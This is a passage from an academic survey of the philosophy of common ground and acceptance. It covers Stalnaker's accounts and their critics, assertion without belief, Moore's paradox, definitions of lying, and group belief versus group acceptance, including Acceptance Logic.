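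García-Carpintero thinks this begs the question. The sentences "I have to pick up my sister" and "I have a sister whom I have to pick up" are, by Stalnaker's own account of their meaning, true in exactly the same worlds, and the same background applies to both. Yet someone who rejects the longer sentence may also be denying that the speaker has a sister. García-Carpintero concludes that the words "my sister" mark the sister's existence as background by convention, while Stalnaker hoped to explain these effects without such conventions. García-Carpintero seems to be right, but this barely affects the definition of common ground, which doesn't cover how words come to carry presuppositions.

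### Is acceptance too loose?

Bob accepts that the baby is a boy, so he will probably avoid saying "she" until Alice gets off the bus, but he won't change his daughter's name. Knowing only that someone accepts something tells us very little about what they will do, because acceptance in the broad sense includes supposing, pretending, conjecturing and believing, which lead people to act differently.

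Green shows that this matters within a conversation too. In one case, two astrophysicists are planning a space flight. One conjectures that P, and the other asserts that if P, then Q. Both statements enter the common ground, and Q follows from them. But it would be irrational to launch a spacecraft as though Q were established, because Q is only as secure as the conjecture. In another case, A tells B a tall tale about climbing a mountain, and B takes it as fact. Both accept that A camped at 14,000 feet, and both accept that both accept it, so the case meets the definition of common ground, although B has clearly misunderstood.

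Green proposes that people keep several common grounds, for instance one for established facts and another for suppositions. This solves the problem of the spacecraft, because Q is then placed with the conjectures. Green points out that people can write things down, so keeping track of several common grounds need not be too much work. The talk abstract *Common Ground, Acceptance, and Conversation Plans* (UQAM, 2026) also notes that speakers treat some of their common ground as true only for certain conversational purposes, and connects this with their plans for the conversation.

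Bob goes along with "he" because he believes that Alice has made a mistake, that it doesn't matter, and that correcting her would embarrass her. This explanation is much like Paglieri's account of the builder and works just as well, so Stalnaker does not need acceptance to explain behaviour by itself. Acceptance adds a record of the premise that the two of them are now using, which Alice needs to know about whatever Bob's reasons were. This also supports keeping belief in the higher levels of the definition, since their beliefs about the premise allow them to coordinate.

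### The veiled bribe

A police officer stops a driver for speeding. The driver says he is in a hurry and asks whether there is "any way we can settle this right now". He is offering a bribe, the officer knows it, and each can see that the other knows. But neither has acknowledged it, and the driver can still say he was only asking whether he could pay the fine on the spot.

Stalnaker's 2014 book allows that people can mutually believe something that is not common ground, because one of them is not prepared to acknowledge it. This seems to describe the bribe correctly. Geurts objects that this view contradicts the rest of the theory. If believing something entails accepting it, then people mutually accept whatever they mutually believe. And if common ground is whatever they mutually accept, the bribe must be common ground.

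One response is that the bribe isn't really a matter of mutual belief, since the driver's wording may leave a little doubt at some level. But two people who have done this before could be quite certain of each other and still keep the bribe off the record. Another response is that the bribe is common ground but unmentionable. Green notes that etiquette, ethics or prudence can keep people from mentioning things that are in the common ground. This fits a family that avoids talking about a recent divorce, but it fits the driver less well. His answering "What bribe?" would be a recognised move, whereas a relative who said "What divorce?" would only cause confusion.

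It is better to give up the claim that believing something entails accepting it for the purpose of a conversation. The baby case requires this, because Bob believes that his daughter is a girl but does not use this as a premise in talking to Alice. Stalnaker's remark about defaults also suggests it. If belief is only the default, people normally accept what they believe but may not when they have an interest in not acknowledging it. The drawback is that acceptance in conversation no longer includes all belief and becomes much closer to what Cohen and Bratman mean by the word.

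A theory that relies on acknowledgement needs an account of what acknowledgement is. Some of Stalnaker's followers speak of an "official" common ground, mainly in debates about lying. Keiser (2020), in *The Limits of Acceptance*, considers several ways of making that notion precise and finds that none gives a clear, non-circular test. Theorists risk counting something as official just when people treat it as common ground.

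In *The Structure of Open Secrets*, Berstler argues that people who follow the norms around an open secret rely on at least two separate contexts at once. Suppose everyone in an office knows that the director drinks, but nobody mentions it or mentions that they are not mentioning it. For Berstler, the drinking is an open secret because there is a norm against acknowledging it, and that norm is an open secret too. The staff might use a context that includes the drinking when they schedule important meetings for the morning, and one that leaves it out when they explain the schedule. Berstler's later *Non-Epistemic Deniability* extends this work to plausible deniability and, as MIT News reported in 2026, treats open secrets as one of several ways people create it.

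### Levels without end

Stalnaker's definitions require infinitely many levels of belief or acceptance. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson object that a speaker and hearer could know that something was mutual, and not merely shared, only by making infinitely many checks before the next sentence. Geurts thinks this objection fails because nobody has to check the levels one by one. In the airport case, two facts were enough to establish all of them.

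A harder objection to answer is that, even if people can establish every level at once, the definition seems to require each of them to have infinitely many beliefs. Stephen Schiffer replied that most of this knowledge is implicit. An Oxford philosopher who has never thought about it still knows that his maternal grandmother was not married to Mussolini. Geurts answers that the philosopher would say so at once if asked, but that nobody would readily agree that they know that the other person knows that they know, and so on through 76 levels. Possible-worlds models do produce all the levels, with as few as two worlds. But these models also imply that people believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, so they are poor evidence about what is actually in people's minds.

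Kent Bach and Robert Harnish stop at the third level. They allow that spies might differ at the fourth level or higher, but doubt that whole communities could have beliefs at those levels. Three levels are enough for Alice and Bob on the bus, because Bob only needs to know that Alice takes the baby for a boy and that she thinks he does too.

In *Convention* (1969), Lewis kept all the levels without requiring people to hold endless beliefs. He defined his version of common ground in terms of reasons to believe, and a person can have a reason to believe something without believing it. When the lights go out, the two people sitting together each have reason to believe that they are in that situation. The situation gives each of them reason to believe that the other has this reason, and gives both reason to believe that the power has failed. Lewis argued that such conditions, together with some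 assumptions about rationality and background knowledge, generate reasons at every level. His proof had gaps, which later writers have filled in several ways. On this account, the two people have endless reasons but form beliefs only about the first few levels, where it makes a practical difference.

### Common ground as commitments

Common belief and common acceptance are both *mentalist* accounts, because they build common ground out of states of mind. Lewis's reasons point towards *normative* accounts, which build it out of what people are entitled or obliged to do. Geurts defends a version that builds it out of commitments, where C_xy(p) means that x is committed to y to the truth of p.

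Suppose Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof, and Barney nods. Each is now committed to the other to there having been a squirrel. In symbols, with f for Fred and b for Barney, both C_fb(p) and C_bf(p) hold. If Barney says instead that he has never seen a squirrel in the neighbourhood, he declines to share Fred's commitment but recognises that Fred has it, which is C_bf(C_fb(p)). Geurts calls this recognition "acceptance", but it is a relation between two people and has little to do with Stalnaker's attitude. Geurts then proposes a general principle:

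If C_xy(p), then C_yx(C_xy(p)).

Nobody is committed to another person unless that person accepts the commitment. Promises make this principle plausible. If Fred says he will mow the lawn and Wilma laughs it off, she cannot later hold him to it. The principle also applies to its own results, which produces an endless series of commitments about commitments. This is harmless because a person can have a commitment without thinking about it.

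García-Carpintero also favours a normative view, partly because speakers sometimes lack the intentions that Grice's followers ascribe to them. For example, a clerk at an airport information desk says that a plane will arrive on time but does not care whether anyone believes it. She has still made an assertion, and a passenger who has heard that the plane has only just taken off can object that she cannot know it will be on time. García-Carpintero adds that questions and commands change the context as well as assertions do, and that a list of propositions does not capture the difference between the three.

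The main reply comes from Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*. Harris imagines a speaker who commits himself to p, after which he and his hearer both mistakenly come to believe that he committed himself to the opposite. On Geurts's theory, the original commitment may still stand and even be common ground, but it will not affect what either of them does, because they will act on their beliefs. Harris concludes that people have good reason to care more about each other's beliefs, including beliefs about commitments, than about the commitments themselves.

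Applied to the baby and the bribe, the accounts differ as follows.

| View | Baby, if Bob lets the mistake pass | Veiled bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Only worlds with a boy remain, but the set does not show that Bob is just going along | The set may include or exclude worlds without a bribe, and nothing in the view decides which |
| Common belief | That the baby is a boy is not common ground | The bribe is common ground |
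| Common acceptance, where belief entails acceptance | Bob accepts both "boy" and "girl" | The bribe is common ground |
| Common acceptance, where belief is only the default | That the baby is a boy is common ground | The bribe is not common ground |
| Shared commitment | That the baby is a boy is common ground if Bob has taken on a commitment to it | The bribe is not common ground, unless the driver's words commit him to it |

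The common-belief account gets both cases wrong. That leaves acceptance, with belief as its default, and shared commitment, and the baby case shows how these two accounts differ. If Bob says only "Ten months", it isn't clear that he has committed himself to anything about the baby's sex. If he says "He's ten months", he has gone further towards committing himself, and if Alice later brings a present for a boy, she could fairly ask why he didn't tell her. In Stalnaker's terms Bob accepts the same thing either way, but the commitment view can explain why he would have more to apologise for after the second answer.

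The commitment view easily explains why the driver only hints at a bribe. He wants the officer to get the message without being bound by it himself. Geurts treats this as a rare exception to the rule that mutual belief brings mutual commitment by default. Camp's *Just saying, just kidding* shows that hinting doesn't fully protect a speaker, because listeners can hold him to an off-record message if every reasonable interpretation of his words involves a commitment to it. The driver is fairly safe because "settle this right now" can reasonably mean paying the fine, but he would not be safe if he had also folded a banknote into his licence.

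Geurts himself expects that a full theory will need both mental states and commitments, and the roadside case supports him. If the officer takes the money, he does so because he believes the driver has offered it, which no account of commitments alone could explain. But if he pockets it and writes the ticket anyway, the driver cannot complain that the officer broke an agreement, since neither of them committed himself to one.

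## Asserting what one does not believe

The driver who hints at a bribe avoids the commitment he would make by speaking outright. On the standard view, someone who asserts that p also presents herself as believing p. Chan (2007), in *Belief, Assertion and Moore's Paradox*, calls this Gricean idea the Belief Account of Assertion.

Cohen proposes instead that indicative speech expresses acceptance rather than belief. In a chapter of *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* on this question, he uses concessions, admissions and agreements as evidence. Suppose two partners are closing a business and disagree about the value of its van. One of them says "All right, it's worth £8,000", because another month of argument would cost more than the van is worth. She uses that figure in the remaining calculations, though she still thinks the van is worth £6,000. She hasn't lied, and her partner would be foolish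 to conclude that she had changed her mind.

Admissions are harder to separate from belief. "I admit that I broke the window, but I don't believe I did" sounds like a confession made under pressure. The exceptions are formal admissions. For example, a company in a lawsuit might admit that a delivery was late just to shorten the trial, and nobody in court would take this as evidence of what its directors believe.

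### Moore's paradox

If speech expresses only acceptance, people should be able to assert something and add that they don't believe it, but usually they can't. In the 1940s G. E. Moore pointed out that it would be absurd to say that you went to the pictures last Tuesday but don't believe you did, or that you believe a man has gone out but that he hasn't. John N. Williams (not Bernard Williams, who wrote about believing at will) quotes both examples in *Moorean Absurdities and the Nature of Assertion* (1996). Such statements are puzzling because they could easily be true. People forget going to the cinema and have false beliefs about who is at home.

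The standard view has a neat explanation. If an assertion presents the speaker as believing what she asserts, then "p, but I do not believe that p" presents her as being in this state:

B(p ∧ ¬Bp)

She would believe p and also believe that she does not believe it. By axiom 4 of KD45, she would then believe both Bp and ¬Bp, which axiom D rules out. No agent who satisfies the axioms can be in the state this speaker claims for herself.

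If assertion expresses acceptance, the state is different:

Acc(p ∧ ¬Bp)

Now she takes as premises that p and that she does not believe p. No axiom links accepting to believing, so no contradiction follows. The business partner could be in this state about the van. Cohen's view therefore seems to imply that there is nothing wrong with saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it."

His most promising reply is that hearers assume belief unless something suggests otherwise. People accept most things because they believe them, so a speaker who says it is raining, and has no other reason to treat that as true, seems to believe it. If she then denies believing it, her hearers can't work out why she said it. But the partner can say "It's worth £8,000, though I don't believe that for a moment", because everybody knows why she is giving way.

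A weakness of this reply is that people can normally cancel an assumption of this kind easily. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others stayed, but a speaker can add "in fact, they all have" without sounding odd. Moore's sentence, however, sounds acceptable only with a detailed backstory. So the link between plain assertion and belief seems closer than Cohen's reply implies.

Cohen could instead say that plain assertions express belief, while concessions and the like express acceptance. That fits the examples, but he would have to give up his general claim about indicative speech. He would also need a way to identify concessions, since the partner never used the word "concede" and only the setting showed that she was conceding.

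Another option is to deny that Moorean sentences are always absurd. Chan argues that the Belief Account clashes with the view that beliefs must show up in how people are disposed to act, because they imply contradictory things about Moore's paradox. A nervous passenger gripping the armrests might say "This plane is perfectly safe, but I don't believe it", and her neighbour would understand. Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, describes Bruno, a depressed man who believes that his life will be one of frustration and sorrow but knows that this belief comes from his illness. Trying to tell his wife the truth, he goes by his loving family and steady job and says that he has a happy future ahead of him. If he added that he didn't believe it, she would not be baffled.

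In a stranger case from Engel, the reader who trusts the expert on Taoism can say that the sentence about *shi* and *cheng* is true but that he does not believe what it says. He holds the sentence true without understanding it, so this is not Moore's paradox, though it looks like it. The case counts against the *disquotational principle*, which says that anyone who sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it says. It gives Cohen less support, because the reader isn't in a position to assert anything about *shi* on his own account.

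Cohen also cannot say that speech has nothing to do with the absurdity, because a hearer can infer the absurd belief from the spoken sentence only by assuming that the speaker believes what she says. He is tempted to say it because, as Williams notes in a later paper, Moore's sentences are just as absurd to believe silently. The derivation shows why, since the contradiction is between the beliefs and doesn't depend on anyone speaking.

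### A teacher who rejects what she teaches

Many philosophers think that assertion requires even more than belief. According to the *knowledge norm*, best known from Timothy Williamson's defense of it, people should assert only what they know. Hinchman's *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2013) describes two kinds of case that appear to support the norm. One is Moore's paradox, which the norm can explain because knowledge requires belief. The other is a lottery with, say, a million tickets and one prize. The chance that Andrew's ticket has lost is 0.999999, yet before the draw is announced it seems wrong to tell him flatly that it has lost. High probability isn't enough, and the natural explanation is that nobody yet knows whether the ticket has lost.

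Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that the norm is false. Her best-known counterexample is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches nine-year-olds. Stella believes in creationism on faith and thinks evolutionary theory is false. But she recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey calls this a *selfless assertion*, in which the speaker does not believe a claim, for reasons unrelated to evidence, but asserts it because she knows the evidence strongly supports it. Since Stella seems to do nothing wrong, Lackey proposes a weaker norm, under which it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, even if she doesn't believe it.

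Tebben reviews attempts by defenders of the knowledge norm to explain away Stella's case. John Turri ran experiments to find out whether people think that speakers like Stella lack the belief they assert. In the first round, he left out Lackey's statement that the speakers lack it. Participants judged the assertions proper and mostly credited the speakers with belief and knowledge. In the second round, he stated outright that the speakers did not believe what they asserted, and participants still mostly credited them with belief. Tebben replies that Lackey stipulates Stella's state of mind, so participants who reject the stipulation are judging a different case.

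That seems right as a defence of Lackey. But Turri's results still matter because they show how readily people infer belief from assertion. If adults make the inference even when the story they read rules it out, Stella's pupils will probably make it too.

Turri also suggests that Stella speaks for her school or for the educational establishment. When an advertising writer's script says that a toothpaste freshens breath, the manufacturer has asserted this, and the writer hasn't personally done so. Lackey answers that Stella differs from an ordinary speaker only in lacking the belief. Tebben finds this unconvincing, because Stella is also speaking to a class as its teacher. His own answer is Bruno, who speaks only for himself. Tebben adds that Stella's story could be similar. She might regard her creationism as a failing, wish she could believe in evolution, and be unable to overcome her upbringing.

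In Engel's view, as Tebben reports it, selfless asserters accept what they assert. This fits Stella well in class, where she will use the claim that humans evolved to answer questions about fossils and to mark homework. Lehrer holds that knowledge requires acceptance rather than belief, and Cohen holds the same about knowledge gained by inference. If they are right, Stella might know that humans evolved without believing it, and her case would not be a counterexample to the knowledge norm. Tebben likes the strategy but thinks that knowledge requires commitment to a proposition's truth, rather than belief or acceptance. Both versions save the norm by denying that knowledge requires belief, which is a large concession to make for one example.

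### Arguing for a side

The courtroom lawyer is a much better example of speaking for someone else. The jury knows that she will argue for innocence whatever she privately thinks. If she told them "He didn't take it, but I don't believe that", she would ruin the defence, but the remark would be intelligible and would not have Moore's absurdity. She could say much the same to a friend that evening.

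A devil's advocate argues against a proposal in order to test it. Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024), in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, start from a theory by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, on which a person who argues must believe that the premises and the conclusion are acceptable and that the premises justify the conclusion. On this theory, anyone who argues without these beliefs is trying to manipulate the listener. Dalla Rosa and Mancini think the theory is too narrow, because people can argue insincerely and still be arguing. They adapt John Searle's account of promises, on which an insincere promiser doesn't intend to act but takes responsibility for having that intention. Likewise, an arguer need only take responsibility for having the beliefs that the theory requires.

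Announced and unannounced devil's advocates therefore take on different responsibilities. A committee member who attacks a plan to delay it, while pretending to have doubts, is responsible for the beliefs she appears to have. If she says beforehand that she is playing devil's advocate, she takes no responsibility for believing her conclusion, but she still implies that her objections are worth the committee's time. Dalla Rosa and Mancini describe cooperative inquiry, in which arguing is neither quite sincere in the ordinary way nor insincere. Announced devil's advocacy seems similar.

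Researchers are less explicit about what they are doing. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher gives the example of Greger Larson, an Oxford biologist who, with his colleagues, asserted in print that people domesticated dogs twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said 7 out of 10 at most. Fleisher thinks researchers may assert theories they have good reason to doubt, because a field needs people to defend rival theories. He calls their attitude *endorsement*, and in *Defense of Endorsement* he compares it with other substitutes for belief, including acceptance.

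The permission has limits, and Fleisher brings them out with an imaginary biologist, Gerry, who makes three assertions:

1. If a test on fossil DNA gives result x, dogs were domesticated twice.
2. I ran the test and it gave result x.
3. So dogs were domesticated twice.

Gerry's colleagues dispute what the test would show, so she asserts 1 and 3 as an advocate, inviting objections. But they will simply add 2 to the field's evidence, so they need her to have good grounds for it. Sanford Goldberg has proposed that the standard for an assertion depends on what the parties mutually believe about the standards of their conversation. Fleisher objects that a single relaxed standard would let Gerry be as casual about her test results as about her theory. Hearers have to recognize which standard applies to each sentence in a conversation, and Fleisher proposes that they look at which question the sentence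 answers.

### Lies that everyone recognises

A speaker may also say what he doesn't believe for a less respectable reason, such as fear. A witness to a shooting is afraid of the gunman's friends, so he tells the court "I didn't see anything". The court has just watched film of him staring at the gunman from three metres away. He knows that nobody will believe him, and he isn't trying to make anyone believe him.

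Philosophers call this a *bald-faced lie*. Keiser discusses a similar case from Thomas Carson, in which a student has cheated on an exam. The student and the dean both know it, and each knows that the other knows. The dean never punishes students who don't admit their guilt, so the student says "I didn't cheat".

Most people would say that the student lied. But suppose that lying is asserting what one believes to be false, and that asserting something means trying to get the audience to believe it. The student isn't trying to get the dean to believe anything, so she hasn't asserted that she didn't cheat and hasn't lied. The same reasoning applies to the witness.

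Andreas Stokke's definition avoids this result by using Stalnaker's idea that assertions are proposals to add to the common ground. As Marsili (2021), in *Lies, Common Ground and Performative Utterances*, sets it out, A lies to B when some proposition p meets three conditions:

- (a) A says p to B.
- (b) In doing so, A proposes that p become common ground.
- (c) A believes p to be false.

Condition (a) excludes hints. If the student had answered, truthfully, "I revised for six weeks", she would have misled a dean who didn't know better, but she would not have lied. Blečić (2020), in *Bending and Stretching the Definition of Lying*, identifies this exclusion and the inclusion of bald-faced lies as main features of Stokke's proposal.

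Condition (b) involves acceptance. People can accept what they don't believe, as Stokke (2015) stresses, so a speaker can propose that her hearers accept something without hoping that they will believe it. Stokke restricts the condition to what he calls the official common ground, which excludes jokes, plays and assumptions made for the sake of argument.

Condition (c) concerns the speaker's belief, so p may in fact be true. A student who used a calculator and wrongly thought this was cheating would still be lying if she denied cheating.

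The real student meets all three conditions. She says that she didn't cheat, proposes that she and the dean proceed on that basis, and believes it is false. Condition (b) would be a problem if her guilt were already common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* quotes Stalnaker's principle that asserting something incompatible with what the parties presuppose is self-defeating, which would make her denial a strange proposal. Stokke therefore needs both of them to believe she is guilty without having put it on record, as with the veiled bribe. That is plausible here, because the dean's policy depends entirely on what students put on record.

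### Objections and Stokke's replies

An example by Don Fallis raises the opposite problem. In a deserted car park, an informer falsely tells a journalist that the Attorney General was behind a cover-up. He warns that he will say it only once and will deny it if the journalist ever repeats it. The informer is plainly lying, but Fallis argues that he isn't proposing to make anything common ground, since he refuses to let the claim play any further part in the conversation.

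Stokke replies that the informer does make the proposal and would only be pretending otherwise if he later denied it. Keiser thinks this reply undermines Stokke's main test for common ground, *support potential*, which is whether people can repeat or presuppose the information without causing surprise or having to explain themselves. The informer has promised to be surprised, so if his statement is common ground anyway, observing how people talk can no longer settle what is common ground. The older definition handles this case easily because the informer wants the journalist to believe him, but it has difficulty with the case that the other definition handles easily.

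Metaphor causes a related problem. When Mona tells Jack that he is the cream in her coffee, she says something literally false but doesn't lie. Stokke explains this by saying that she isn't proposing to make the literal content common ground. As evidence, Stokke notes that it would be odd for a bystander to add that Jack doesn't realise Mona thinks he is a dairy product. Keiser points out that other continuations are fine, such as saying that it will be bad news for Jack if Mona becomes lactose intolerant. Stokke answers that such remarks presuppose only what the metaphor conveys, that Mona is fond of Jack. But on Stalnaker's theory, presupposing something means taking it to be common ground, so Stokke assumes what needs to be explained.

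As for jokes, Stokke identifies the unofficial common ground by two features. It is temporary, and speakers can easily take back what they contributed. Keiser replies that the student's denial may last only until she leaves the dean's office, while a joke can run for years. The student could also try to take back her denial by explaining that she only wanted to avoid punishment. Stokke says that people could still accuse her of lying, but not a comedian who says she was joking. That is true, but a definition of lying can't rely on prior judgements about who is lying.

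Marsili's objection concerns orders. An officer says "I command you to clean the toilet" to a soldier he is sure will disobey. A second officer then says "When you clean the toilet, use this sponge", which doesn't sound odd. By the test of support potential, the order has made it common ground that the soldier will clean the toilet, but the first officer believes she won't. If what he said counts as "you will clean the toilet", he has met all three conditions, yet nobody would call his order a lie.

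Stokke could say that the officer's words are true, because he really is giving a command. But by the same reasoning, a man who says "I swear that I've booked the restaurant" when he hasn't would not be lying, because he really is swearing. Stokke could instead require that the audience be free to reject a proposal, which soldiers are not. Marsili answers that Stokke counts any attempt to change the common ground as a proposal, and that assertions don't depend on the audience's approval either.

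Defenders of the older definition reply that the student is performing a different act under the rules of an institution, much as a defendant does when entering a plea. Keiser adds that bald-faced lies are marginal, and that it matters more for a theory to get jokes and metaphors right. The appeal to institutional rules works quite well for the student, given the dean's peculiar policy, but badly for the witness, because the court asked him what he saw in order to learn what he believes.

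### When accepting without believing is honest

Stokke's definition has the awkward consequence that Stella is lying. She meets all three conditions, because she says that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, proposes that her class take it as settled, and believes that it is false. She is also lying under the older definition, because she presumably wants her pupils to believe what she says. The same is true of the lawyer, unless her words count as her client's. Both definitions depend on whether a speaker believes what she says, but not on whether her hearers were relying on her beliefs.

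What they may reasonably rely on differs from one setting to another.

| Speaker | What hearers may infer | What would be dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer addressing a jury | There is a case for innocence that the prosecution must answer | Adding "and I personally believe him" |
| Teacher giving a lesson | The best available evidence supports the claim | Teaching something the evidence is against |
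| Announced devil's advocate | The objection deserves an answer | Using figures she knows to be invented |
| Researcher defending a theory | She thinks the theory worth defending | Hiding results that count against it |
| Researcher reporting a result | She believes it and has good grounds | Reporting a test she never ran |
| Witness | He believes what he says | Saying that he saw nothing |

The entries for researchers are open to dispute. Buckwalter, in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, argues that researchers should believe certain of the claims they publish, and that this does the research system more good than harm. Fleisher's Gerry could meet such a norm for her test result. Whether the norm should also cover her theory depends on whether readers in her field know that someone who states a conclusion confidently may only put it at 7 out of 10. Specialists probably know this,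 but newspaper readers probably don't, so Larson did well to give the journalist a number.

A convention of acceptance thus differs from deception in that the hearers know how the practice works, even if they don't know the speaker's private opinion. A jury can treat the defence speech properly without learning what the lawyer thinks, as long as it knows that lawyers argue for their clients whatever their own opinion. A swindler, by contrast, succeeds only with people who don't know what kind of speech they are hearing.

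By this standard, some kindly acceptance is slightly deceptive. Goldstein (2000), responding to Cohen in *Moore's Paradox*, suggests that parents could use Cohen's distinction as a guide and accept what their children say without believing it. A father who tells his daughter "All right, you didn't break it" may have excellent reasons, but she will almost certainly conclude that he believes her, and he is counting on that. Bob, who lets a stranger on the bus go on thinking that his baby is a boy, also relies on her not knowing what he is doing, though it matters much less.

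A witness who tells a bald-faced lie in court is the reverse case. He deceives no one, because nobody ends up with a false belief. He is still dishonest, because the court was entitled to hear what he believed and he testified to something else.

Adults at a public lecture might understand that a teacher like Stella presents the evidence and keeps her faith to herself, but her nine-year-old pupils are likely to assume that she believes every word. She can allow for this by telling them how scientists know what she is teaching. If a pupil asks whether she believes it herself, the convention of the lesson no longer applies to her answer. She can say no, or say that her own beliefs aren't part of the lesson, but if she says yes, she is lying.

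## Acceptance by groups and its logic

In 1992, Raimo Tuomela described a fictional Communist Party of Ruritania which, at the end of the 1980s, held that the capitalist countries would soon perish, although none of its members believed it. Herzig and Lorini use this example to separate what a group accepts from what its members believe. A member who writes a party pamphlet takes the doctrine as a premise, just as the lawyer does with the client's innocence. But a single member could not make this doctrine the party's, while the lawyer can accept a premise alone.

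Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs was a metaphor and meant only that all or most members had the belief. Gilbert and Pilchman point out in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* that Cohen said much the same about ordinary talk of group belief. But Cohen also thought that organisations really do accept things, because they can put their decisions into words. In his view, they cannot believe anything, because they have no feelings.

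The party is a counterexample to Quinton's *summative* account, and an example from Margaret Gilbert shows that the account also fails when the members agree. In her example, the same people make up a college's Food Committee and its Library Committee. As the Food Committee they hold that the college serves too much starch, but as the Library Committee they have no view about starch. Adding up the members' beliefs cannot distinguish the committees, because the beliefs are the same in both.

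Common belief doesn't solve the problem either. It requires every member to believe the proposition, so it excludes the party's doctrine. Herzig and Lorini add that two people who have never met can have a common belief that 2 + 2 = 4 without forming a group.

### Joint commitment

On Gilbert's account, a group believes p when its members have a joint commitment to believe p "as a body". If Jake decides to go to the store, he has a personal commitment and can end it by changing his mind. A joint commitment normally begins when everyone involved openly expresses readiness for it, and no member can end it alone. When acting as members, the people involved owe it to one another to speak as a single believer of p would. They may rebuke anyone who doesn't, but a member can still say "Personally, I doubt it".

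Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, discusses one of Gilbert's examples. Roz thinks it is never right for one country to take up arms against another. Mark insists that a defensive war is justifiable, and Roz says "Yes, indeed" to avoid an argument. Gilbert thinks either of them can now truly say "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable". This would be true even if Mark had also said the opposite of what he thought.

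Because large groups rarely settle their views by asking everyone, Tuomela distinguishes *operative* members, such as a board of directors, from the rest. *Group belief reconceived* (de Ridder, 2022) reports that, on Tuomela's account, the operative members jointly accept a view for the group, and the others tacitly accept it or at least ought to. In *Collective acceptance, social institutions, and social reality*, Tuomela adds that the participants must be collectively committed to what they have accepted.

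### Do groups believe or only accept?

The philosopher K. Brad Wray argues that Gilbert has described a kind of acceptance, because groups adopt such views as a means to their goals. Suppose a capitalist bank offers the Ruritanian party a loan, and the party responds by dropping its doctrine that capitalism will perish. The change looks irrational if the party believed the doctrine, since the loan has no bearing on whether capitalism will perish, but it may be quite sensible if the party only accepted the doctrine.

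Gilbert calls philosophers who share Wray's view *rejectionists*, and replies to them in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002). On the question of truth, she argues that the members' reasons for supporting a view need not be the group's reasons for holding it. In an example that Townsend quotes, three allied states believe that bombing a certain country will achieve their goal. The states' representatives now want the bombing to stop, each for their own reasons. But when they meet, they discuss only whether the bombing works, and they conclude that, given the people they are up against, it may well have the opposite effect. The alliance has changed its view for a reason that bears on whether the view is true, though that reason did not motivate any of the representatives.

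This reply works for the alliance but not for Roz and Mark. Nobody in their conversation offers a reason to think that a defensive war is justifiable, so there is no such reason to attribute to the pair.

Gilbert's other main reply is that a group can form a view without having willed it. For example, six strangers are in a train compartment when one says it is far too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. The six were not a group until they agreed, so no group existed beforehand that could have willed this. The rejectionists hold that whoever accepts something must have willed to accept it, so Gilbert concludes that the strangers' shared view is not an acceptance.

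The conclusion depends on the premise that acceptance is always intentional. If Tuomela is right that people can accept things without intending to, groups presumably can too.

Fran and Trudy are a harder case for Gilbert. They agree that, as a couple, they need to believe their future is bright. After a pause Trudy says, "Our future is indeed bright!", and Fran agrees. Gilbert argues that their decision did not directly produce the belief, because they had to make a further joint commitment. The philosopher Raul Hakli answered in 2006 that making this commitment requires nothing special, and that a group can in principle form a view because it wants to. Gilbert and Pilchman reply that someone might have interrupted the couple, or that one of them might have had second thoughts. But raising an arm is voluntary even though an interruption can prevent it.

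Hakli counts a view as an acceptance if an agent can adopt it by deciding to. Adam, Louis and Demolombe's *Formalising the institutional interpretation of actions in an extended BDI logics* gives his definition of acceptance as a decision to treat p as true in what one says and does, whatever one believes. The witness who would die unless she testified convincingly could not decide to believe the butler innocent. Fran and Trudy needed only a short conversation to adopt their view, so it is an acceptance by Hakli's criterion. The party's doctrine is also an acceptance by this criterion.

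Gilbert and Pilchman also object that philosophers developed the distinction between belief and acceptance by thinking about individuals, so there may be no reason to expect it to fit groups. The warning is fair, but the distinction still matters when someone has to decide whether a group is lying.

Jennifer Lackey has pressed this point with an example about the tobacco company Philip Morris. Every member of its board believes that smoking is addictive and harmful, but they jointly agree on the official position that it is neither. On Gilbert's account, the company then believes that position, so it would be hard to accuse it of lying when it advertises it.

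Two recent proposals try to save group belief from this objection. Townsend, drawing on Hieronymi, suggests that the members must be jointly committed to p as true, which requires them to have settled the question of whether p. The allies did so, but the tobacco board settled only what it would be good to say. De Ridder considers requiring the operative members to believe that their way of reaching a joint view is likely to lead to the truth. A board that chooses its position by what will sell cigarettes does not meet this condition. De Ridder accepts that genuine group belief is then much rarer than Gilbert's followers have thought.

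The proposals leave many of Gilbert's cases without a name, and "acceptance" suits them well. *Group Belief*, which defends a minimal form of the summative account, also uses "group acceptance" for views that no member holds. Groups can therefore both believe and accept. The allies arguably believe that the bombing isn't working, while the Ruritanian party and the tobacco board only accept their official positions.

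### A formula for acceptance in a role

Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin, Benoit Gaudou and Andreas Herzig developed Acceptance Logic to describe attitudes like the party's. They wanted to specify groups of artificial agents that could create and change their own institutions without an outside designer. *Anchoring Institutions in Agents' Attitudes* (Gaudou et al., 2008) introduced the logic, and *The logic of acceptance* (Lorini et al., 2009) developed it further.

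The basic formula is A_{I:x}p, where I is a set of agents and x is a social context, such as a party, a team or a game. It means that the agents in I accept p while functioning together as members of x. Its truth condition has the same form as the one for belief:

A_{I:x}p is true at w if and only if p is true at every world v such that w R_{I:x} v.

The relation R_{I:x} picks out the worlds that the agents in I allow for when they act together as members of x. A model for common belief needs only the individual relations, because they determine the group's relation. In Acceptance Logic, each set of agents has its own relation in each context, which cannot be computed from the relations of its members. This is how the logic represents Gilbert's and Tuomela's claim that a group's view does not reduce to individual attitudes.

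The formula A_{I:x}p is weaker than it looks. If R_{I:x} leads nowhere from w, then every proposition is true at all the worlds it leads to, because there are none. A_{I:x}p then holds whatever p is, including when p is a contradiction, written ⊥. Lorini and colleagues use this to express membership. A_{I:x}⊥ means that the agents in I are not functioning together as members of x, so its negation means that they are:

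¬A_{I:x}⊥

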